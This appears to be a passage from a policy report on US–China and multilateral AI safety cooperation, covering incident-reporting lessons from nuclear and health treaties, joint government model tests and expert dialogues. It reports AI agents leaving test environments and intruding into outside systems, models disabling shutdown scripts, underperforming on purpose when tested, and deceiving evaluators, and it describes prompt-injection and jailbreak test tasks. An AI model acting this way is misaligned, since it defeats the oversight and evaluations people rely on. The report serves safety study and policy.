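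The United States and China have also cooperated directly on nuclear science and security. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from a far more advanced partner. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a technical exchange in 1994, but it ended within about five years amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. The two countries later cooperated on protecting nuclear material, and in 2016 their governments opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official contact on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation. NTI and two Chinese bodies held an unofficial dialogue at the training centre in July 2026.

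The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a trade on a much larger scale, in which countries received civilian nuclear help, including help with safety, in return for not building nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager compare it to their technology-sharing deal. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although American promises to defend allies explain part of this. Critics object that civilian help spreads knowledge useful for weapons. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries given such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor supplied by Canada.

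### Duties to report accidents and outbreaks

On the morning of April 28, 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had exploded two days earlier. Moscow announced the accident that evening, after Sweden started asking questions. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as its hub.

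Health officials already had a reporting system, but it covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever when SARS, a new and deadly lung disease, appeared in China in late 2002. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak some three months after the first known cases, without breaking those rules. Governments adopted much broader International Health Regulations in 2005. The two systems deal with the same design problems:

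| | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must report | A radioactive release that crosses or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety | A few named diseases, and any event that meets two of four criteria, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event |
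| Who receives the report | The Agency and the states that may be affected | WHO |
| Contact point | Reachable at all times | Reachable at all times |
| Protection of the reporter | It can give information in confidence | Other states must justify serious restrictions on travel and trade |

A reporting threshold based on harm can let governments stay silent about accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to threaten health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. An AI threshold based on harm would have the same weakness. After the alarm in June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop their test. A duty to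 report any agent that leaves its test environment would depend less on such judgements.

The effect of a deadline also depends on when it starts. A government that must report within 24 hours of its assessment can delay the report by assessing slowly, so the health regulations also require it to assess urgent events within 48 hours. A deadline that started only at the end of an assessment would not have limited the weeks that OpenAI spent checking facts before it warned Australia. Contact points are much easier to arrange than deadlines, and OpenAI could have written to one instead of a generic email address.

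The hardest problem is that countries often suffer for reporting. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on November 24, 2021. Within days Britain, the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's report. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for good science. The International Health Regulations require countries to justify such restrictions, but WHO cannot punish those that don't. Other governments could conclude that they would be better off looking less carefully for new variants.

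Local officials face similar incentives. A national duty to report achieves little if the first people to notice a danger expect to be punished. On December 31, 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked China for more information the next day, and Chinese officials replied on January 3. That same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

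Governments may also withhold information because others will profit from it. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus with WHO after learning that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from one of them. In 2011, WHO's members agreed that companies using such samples would contribute vaccines or money in return. A country that supplied data on AI incidents might likewise expect access to the defences developed from it.

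American aviation protects people who report safety problems better than either treaty does. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI company might be more open with a safety institute that cannot fine it than with a regulator that can, although victims such as the Australian government would object to immunity for serious breaches.

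Outside evidence also discourages governments from withholding information, because they gain less from silence if others will find out anyway. In 1986, Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, which made it harder to conceal. The 2005 International Health Regulations let WHO act on reports from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources, and require the government concerned to respond.

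Governments and companies are more likely to warn others of an accident when staying silent would put them in danger. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of any accident with a nuclear weapon that might start a war. Each had a strong reason to do so, since the other could mistake the accident for an attack. A government might have the same reason to warn a rival if an AI agent broke into the rival's military network. Most AI incidents would not provide that reason, and a company or government that reported one would mainly expect embarrassment and lawsuits.

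### Why AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, governments owned the weapons and knew most of the secrets about them. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) needed permission from the U.S. and Soviet governments to study their nuclear test sites. With AI, private companies hold the secrets, and governments often need the companies' permission to examine them. A president can promise to warn a rival country about AI accidents, but can keep that promise only if companies report the accidents to the government first.

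Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. After the Cold War, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. This took 20 years, and Russia could not have used the diluted uranium in weapons without enriching it again. By contrast, a company that deletes a dangerous AI model cannot easily prove that it has kept no copy, because the copy would fit on a few disks. Thieves can also copy a model without removing the original. But easy copying also means that safety fixes can reach every country in a day.

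American and Soviet experts argued for years about a factor of two in explosive yield, but they agreed on what they were measuring. A kiloton means the same thing everywhere, and an explosion's seismic waves cross borders, so other countries can detect it without the testing government's cooperation. Even a hidden warhead can be detected. In 1989, a Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from a nuclear missile aboard a cruiser from up to 70 metres away. An AI model has no comparable physical signature, and its abilities have no agreed unit. A model's score can change with the tools and time it is given and the safeguards its developer switches off, so two honest testers may reach different conclusions about the same system.

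AI is easier to examine than nuclear weapons in one respect. Foreign scientists could not borrow a Soviet warhead to study, but anyone can test a model that its developer has released to the public, and can download some Chinese models and study them in detail. A foreign institute can therefore gather much of its evidence without asking a rival government. It cannot do this with unreleased systems, such as the prototype responsible for most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

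## Joint tests: what government AI institutes share, and what rivals could share

Two institutes can test the same AI model in good faith and score it differently, so a government can rely on a foreign institute's results only if it knows how that institute tests. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have been learning each other's methods by testing the same models together. China is not among them, so their experience is direct evidence of what friendly governments share but only indirect evidence of what rivals could share.

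### Ten members with different purposes

The Network's members are government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, they dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and narrowed its work to the science of evaluation, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That science is about designing tests whose results other people can interpret and repeat. Britain coordinates the Network in 2026.

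The members give different reasons for taking part. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a press release from the technology ministry, DSIT, that the aim was to "make trust the foundation of progress". The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

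A government can support an agreed way to score a test whether it wants to reassure its public or to spread its own standards. This may have helped the Network survive a change of American administration two months after its first meeting. But the American statement leaves little room for a Chinese member.

### The three exercises

The Network has published three joint tests:

| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | What the models had to do |
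|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Answer questions on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge |
| Language test, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Respond safely to harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Two unnamed models in each of two strands | Use software tools without committing fraud or leaking data, in nine languages; solve hacking puzzles |

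Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the scores matter now only for what they revealed about testing.

The pilot was a proof of concept, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. It used a model that Meta lets anyone download, so the institutes didn't need any company's secrets. The American institute ran the general knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model scored much higher in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, concluded in its overview that testing in many languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

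For the language test, the institutes started with about 700 prompts in English. Some asked for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and others were "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, though for some languages only in part. Singapore then tested both models with these prompts on its own platform, Moonshot. A third model marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language marked the same responses.

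In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported that, on average across languages, people judged 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's to be acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the highest-scoring language.

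The agent test gave models software tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's data or money. A third group of tasks was harmless but risky, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name. The test had 156 tasks in each language, and two models acted as judges alongside human annotators.

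*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agents passed 46% and 23% of their tasks on average. These pass rates do not measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, execution failed on about 30% of the harmless tasks.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models on 40 professional-level puzzles and 79 easier ones, usually with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see whether it affected the results. The United States did not take part in the agent test, but the testers used a version of the harder puzzles that CAISI had published online.

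### What one institute would have missed

Many of the most useful lessons came from people who knew a particular language or legal system. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, noticed that one prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been harmless there. The Canadians also had to correct machine translations heavily because the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

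Native speakers also noticed that models refuse differently in different languages. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat "no", which would sound impolite. In Cantonese and Farsi, a model sometimes steered the user towards a legal alternative without saying it was refusing. A tester in London or Washington who counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I cannot" would undercount them.

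Comparison with human annotators showed the limits of the automated judge. In the language test, the judge disagreed with the annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, it accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended consulting a legal professional. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

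Disagreement was more common in the agent test, where the two automated judges differed from people on about 23% and 28% of tasks. One mistake was classifying a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Governments and companies increasingly use automated judges because people are slow and expensive, so a foreign institute's score may depend on a judge that makes similar errors.

Human annotators also sometimes disagreed about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some gave a verdict even in doubtful cases, while others marked those cases as impossible to assess. An institute working alone with one annotator would have recorded that person's opinion as a fact about the model.

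Members also improved each other's designs. After feedback on the language test, Singapore hid the automated judge's verdicts from annotators so that the verdicts would not influence them. The French institute noticed that the judge had to work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. The institute rewrote the judge's instructions to omit that step and added a question about whether the tools had worked, so that testers could tell a safe agent from an incompetent one.

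Translating the agents' tools caused problems that an English-only test would not have had. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the software the agent had to search, the search failed for reasons unrelated to safety. The institutes checked by hand for such mismatches but could not test every translated function.

A careful institute could have learned other lessons alone, but the joint test let several governments learn them at once. In the hacking strand, one model used up its whole text allowance on 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the allowance made almost no difference because the model spent the extra text unproductively. On about half of the easier puzzles, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A government that ran each puzzle once could therefore easily contradict one that ran it ten times, even if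 both used identical models.

The joint tests also produced conflicting reports. Seah and colleagues found that one hacking model, Model E, did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model F was hardly affected. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the decline to Model F. The institutes did not publish the models' names, so an outside reader cannot simply repeat the test to find out which report is right.

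Members published their methods in detail and worked almost entirely with public test questions, but they did not say which model had earned which score, even when the models were already public. Governments also learned nothing about unreleased systems from the exercises. An institute may learn about such systems through its own arrangements with companies, but the joint tests did not require it to share that knowledge.

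### Who ran the models

Taking part in a test can mean anything from translating a few hundred prompts to controlling the whole experiment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to code what each member did in each exercise. This gave 29 records, since the United States missed the agent test. The paper codes design authority (control over what to test and how to score it) separately from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, funding and model access a test needs).

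The table shows the number of exercises in which each member had a documented role of each kind:

| Member | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
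| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya, the Network's only African member, annotated Kiswahili responses in the language test. It did more in the agent test, where it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with their tools. France was the only other member outside the leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran and scored Kenya's tasks with its own platform and instruments, and no report mentions Kenya running a model.

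Similarly, Canada translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi but has no documented model runs. Canada is rich and has a strong AI research community, so poverty alone cannot explain the division of work.

Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least power to change the instruments. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors, and the language test gives a further reason for caution. In that test, the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and the disagreement rate for Kiswahili was no more than 5%. A simpler explanation for the errors in the agent test is that the judges were weak in Telugu,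 Hindi and Kiswahili, since one judge's developer claimed support only for English.

The documents may also omit some members' roles, because reports tend to describe the leaders' work more fully. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so the other seven members' roles in that exercise are unknown. The documents also cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle this.

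A government that only annotates someone else's results has to trust whoever produced them. An institute that can rerun a test has its own source of information, which Fey and Ramsay found a go-between needs. Nothing in the published record indicates that Kenya could have checked Singapore's phishing results during the exercise if it had doubted them.

Running tests need not be expensive. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, and the two most independent had modest resources. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours on advanced chips, paid for by an American foundation. A South African team relied on university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. These projects were far smaller than an evaluation of a frontier model, and Adan and colleagues concede that their definition of independence partly guarantees a link with control over resources. Still,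 the examples suggest that a newcomer could take over one part of a joint test without a large budget.

Adan and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which each participant would get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would complicate coordination, but repeating work also has scientific value. In the language test, Australia reran the Mandarin prompts and Japan the Japanese ones to see whether a different computing set-up affected the results. An institute can also borrow expertise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists researchers from five outside organisations who helped with Australia's share of the language test.

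### Agreed practice and its gaps

The joint tests produced lessons, but publishing them in an appendix does not change how other people test. In December 2025, members met researchers and companies in San Diego to look for common ground, and in February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each. Members already had evidence of this from the joint tests.

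In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, to compare the software's grades with human judgements on a sample, and to keep full records of what the model did.

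Much of the advice concerns "elicitation", which means finding the prompts and settings that bring out a model's real abilities. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will overstate the model's abilities, because some prompts do well by luck. The document therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for calculating the reported score. The last set must stay unseen until that final step.

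The document does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, expert assessment of specialised skills, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. A government would most need these evaluations to judge the gravest risks.

That same month, the Hugging Face intrusion exposed one of these gaps. The document warns that models may cheat by looking for test answers online, and it recommends cutting off internet access and isolating the test environment. But it refers readers to other publications for advice on isolating agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will now give particular attention to agents.

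The origins of the guidance suggest that the United States has influenced other members of the Network at least as much as they have influenced it. The guidance builds on a draft standard from NIST, and NIST said the preliminary agreement in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts. Other members gained a detailed method they might not have developed alone, and the United States gained foreign users for its standard. The guidance is not binding, and agreeing on how to test a model does not commit a government to act on the result.

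How much evaluators should reveal was still an open question in February. Lara Thurnherr had examined it for the British and American institutes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), and emphasised that the factors behind such decisions change and need continuous monitoring. Canada's institute answered in July with *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry, ISED. The institute argues for openness by default, and says evaluators should explain why they ran a test, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

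In its example of uncertainty, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. By the same method, a 46% pass rate on the agent test's 156 tasks would have a range of about 38% to 54%. If two governments found pass rates of 42% and 50%, the difference would give neither a reason to accuse the other of bad testing.

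The Canadian institute would withhold questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks, because they may contain dangerous knowledge, and successful jailbreaks, because they could serve as instructions for misuse. It would also avoid publishing all the questions in a test, because developers may train new models on them, and a high score would then mean little. An evaluator that withholds dangerous questions can still describe how it built and checked them, and perhaps publish invented examples.

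An evaluator would also share different details with different audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, including Network members, could receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and a developer could receive full details of its own model's weaknesses. China's government would presumably fall outside the trusted group, but Chinese developers would not necessarily be excluded. If a Canadian tester found a serious flaw in a Chinese company's model, the safest course might be to tell the company directly. Safety information could then reach China without passing between the two governments.

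This approach works only if the withheld material is a small part of the test. That is true of tests for biased answers or poor translations. But in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, most of the questions are sensitive, and a reader who cannot see them has to trust the tester.

### Four risks of working with a rival

The members of the Network are mostly allies, so they have less to fear from each other than the United States and China do. Bucknall and colleagues examined what could go wrong when rivals work together on technical AI safety. They compared four risks across four areas of work and rated each combination:

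| Area of work | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

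The two columns about capabilities concern capability spillover. Evaluations can cause it because elicitation is useful to people other than testers. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved models' performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions. Tests can also become targets for developers. A team that wants to build a model for hacking, for instance, can use a good hacking test to measure its progress.

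Sharing a technique can help a rival catch up without improving the best models. Suppose an American institute shares an elicitation technique that American companies already use but Chinese companies do not. The best models get no better, but the Chinese companies move closer to the lead. If the technique were new to both sides, each might gain equally, leaving the gap unchanged, although both would then have more powerful systems to control.

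Joint tests could also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak. Sabotage is another risk. A collaborator could hide a "backdoor" (a secret way in) in code that both sides will use or, if given access to the other side's computers, use them for something harmful.

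Verification keeps the first two risks low because it checks a claim that one side has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare two tasks. In one, an inspector has to discover what data a developer used to train a model. In the other, the inspector has a model and a dataset and only has to confirm or refute the claim that the developer trained the model on that dataset. The second task can produce a yes or no without revealing anything else. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe it, similarly limited what inspectors could learn by allowing the aircraft to carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

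Researchers could apply the same idea to computing power. If a state claimed that a company's training run had used no more than a certain amount, a device in the data centre might confirm this without revealing what the model had learned. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues judged that such methods were at an early stage. Developing them could require knowledge of how advanced chips work, and an inspector who visited a data centre might learn about its security. A rival could also design a checking tool with a hidden flaw that let the rival fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. If both sides help to build a tool, each also has more reason to trust its results.

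Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents or a format for companies' safety plans. They received the lowest ratings because they mostly write down what both sides already know. For example, two governments could agree, without revealing any secrets, on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before a company has to report it, and who receives the report. The main danger is political, because states and companies have used technical standards to favour their own industries and could do the same with protocols.

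Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computer cluster shared for safety research could also train dangerous models. Software for running tests carries much less risk. Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect are both open source, so a Chinese institute could already use either without joining anything.

### How far to trust the ranking

The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, all of whom worked at institutions in Europe or North America. Nobody has measured these risks directly. Chinese officials might rank the areas differently. They could worry more about inspectors in data centres than about comparing test methods, particularly if the inspectors came from the country that restricts China's supply of chips.

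Each area also contains both safe and dangerous projects. Evaluations, for example, include comparing how often two models give biased answers and comparing how well they design a virus. The bias comparison probably carries less risk than some verification research that depends on details of chip design. A government should therefore rate the risk of each project. Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid evaluations or infrastructure altogether.

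Their paper deliberately leaves out the benefits. This matters for protocols, which are safe largely because they convey little new information. Two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident without either learning of a single one. The definition would become useful later, because neither country could interpret the other's totals if one counted only incidents that caused harm and the other counted every agent that left its test environment. It would also make future warnings easier to understand, but it would not make either government send them.

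The ranking applies to rivals, so it does not conflict with the Network members' choice to start with evaluations, one of the two harder areas, instead of verification or protocols. Britain loses little if Japan learns its elicitation techniques. AI safety institutes also exist largely to evaluate models, so evaluation was the natural place for them to start.

The details of their work fit the ranking better. The institutes chose models that were already public, used mostly public questions, and began with differences between languages. These choices avoided most of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues associate with evaluations. The July 2026 guidance is a protocol because it sets out agreed procedures. The published work between friendly governments has therefore stayed close to what the framework would recommend for rivals. The institutes may have chosen public materials only because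 they were cheap and convenient, so this does not show that the framework is right.

A joint exercise that included China would be a better test of what rivals could share. Washington and Beijing plan to exchange testing practices, which could mean protocols if the two sides describe their procedures, or evaluations if they share the actual tests.

The language test could serve as a template for such an exercise. An American and a Chinese institute would each download the same two open models, perhaps one from each country, and run them on its own computers, so neither would need access to the other's machines. They would agree on a few hundred harmful requests in English and Mandarin, leaving out any about weapons or hacking. Each would score all the responses before seeing the other's scores, and they would then discuss every disagreement.

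Chinese testers might well notice things the Network has missed. The Network tested Mandarin twice without a member from mainland China. In the agent test, both automated judges were stricter than human annotators in Mandarin, although they were more lenient in most languages. Researchers in Beijing or Shanghai could help work out whether the judges misread the Mandarin or the annotators were unusually lenient.

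Each side would mainly learn how the other tests. Suppose the Chinese institute consistently scored the same responses 10 points higher than the American one. If it later announced that a new Chinese model had responded safely 90% of the time, American officials could roughly estimate that their own institute might have put the figure at 80%. The adjustment might not hold for a different kind of test or model, but the officials could interpret the claim better than they can now.

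They would still have to trust that the Chinese institute had reported its result honestly and had tested the model the company was actually using. Practice on public models cannot solve this problem for unreleased systems, which is why verification work is needed as well. The history of nuclear testing suggests starting that work before there is an agreement to verify, as the Group of Scientific Experts did. AI is moving too quickly for governments to wait 16 years for negotiations, but American and Chinese researchers could begin with a narrow problem, such as proving how much computing power a training run used, while their governments still argue about whether to limit it.

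## Expert dialogues and scientific reports: how non-state participants reach governments

American and Chinese scientists already meet to agree on which AI risks matter most, and several organisations carry expert opinion to governments. These groups mainly collect and rank published findings, because few of their members are allowed to reveal company secrets. Company staff know more but have interests of their own.

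### Five routes to officials

The routes differ in who picks the experts and who receives the result:

| Route | Who chooses the participants | Who controls the text | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers to an independent writing team | The writers | Governments, before a summit |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them | The panel | All UN members |
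| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | The participants, by consensus | Anyone who reads the statement |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government and its partners | The writers and a steering committee | Governments, research funders and companies |
| Unofficial US–China talks | The host organisations | Often there is no public text | Whoever the participants brief at home |

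Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Australia's adviser was Liming Zhu, a research director at the country's national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can support the report without accepting any of its conclusions.

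China nominated an adviser to the report, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI nevertheless reviewed the draft, while no Chinese developer did. The report also reached Washington through a think tank there, which held a seminar on it that month, as Xu (2026) described in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*.

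Bengio and colleagues warned in the report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A government that read this in February had a fair description of the general problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It could not have learned that OpenAI's agents were about to cause that intrusion, because the report is based on existing research.

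The UN panel has the widest mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarize the evidence each year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its members serve as individuals, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel gives states without an AI industry the same summary as other states, much as Keohane hoped a secretariat would. Its main handicap is opposition from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

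The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, brings together senior scientists from China and the West, who publish short statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including improving itself without human approval and deceiving its regulators.

Singapore's process is closer to industry. Its government held a two-day scientific exchange in May 2026, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with Oskar Galeev. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed as individuals, including employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also contributed, but nobody from the American one. The document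 calls on leaders of the main AI powers to agree on sharing information, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research would not be enough without incentives to use it.

Private talks are the hardest route to assess. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen since 2023, according to a column in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In some, called Track 1.5, officials attend in a private capacity. Publishing little lets participants speak frankly, but it also means outsiders can rarely show that a meeting changed anything.

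### Expert warnings in a Chinese government document

Non-state participation is easier to trace in written guidance. On September 14, 2026, less than two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington, the Chinese standards committee TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The national internet regulator supervised the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters came from 26 research institutes, universities and companies, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

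Several of the risks in it match earlier expert statements closely:

| Risk | Earlier expert statement | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Beijing, 2024: no system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help | AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and its pace and direction might exceed human control |
| Deceiving evaluators | Beijing, 2024: no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about its dangers | Models may deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities |
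| Attacking computer systems | Beijing, 2024: no system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack other systems |
| Leaving test environments | Singapore, 2026: developers should confine agents so that mistakes stay contained | Models have broken out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems |

The last entry comes from a box of examples that the drafters attribute to industry reports. Some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test. The shutdown example resembles an experiment that Palisade Research, an American group, published in 2025. The drafters then mention models that escaped isolation to improve their test scores and broke into real systems. They name no company, but OpenAI's agents had done this two months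 earlier.

In the Framework, TC260 also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a danger to the AI supply chain, a complaint about American limits on chip sales. American and Chinese officials can therefore both endorse "AI safety" while disagreeing about whether American policy is one of the dangers.

The document is guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to observe those checks. Guidance can later become mandatory, however. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

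### Contact, research or incidents?

A match between two documents does not show that one influenced the other, because Chinese drafters might have learned of these risks from foreign experts, Chinese researchers or the news.

The timing is reasonably consistent with expert contact having influenced the Framework. The Beijing statement came six months before the first version, and the newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time that this version already covered frontier risks substantially. The second version added a principle about preventing loss of control (China Daily, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as an account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

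Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, as AI Safety in China reported. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Zhou belongs to an international network and holds a position inside the body that drafts the rules, as Haas's theory of expert communities would predict.

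But Zhou is a Chinese researcher and could have learned about deceptive models without going to Singapore. Chinese work on the subject has grown quickly. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in its 2024 survey. Its 2026 report, as quoted in The Korea Times, found that monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. These counts do not measure the papers' quality or show that officials read them. However, the internet regulator published Wang Yingchun's commentary on the 2025 Framework, which is one sign that some officials do read work by Chinese researchers. Wang is a researcher at Zhou's laboratory.

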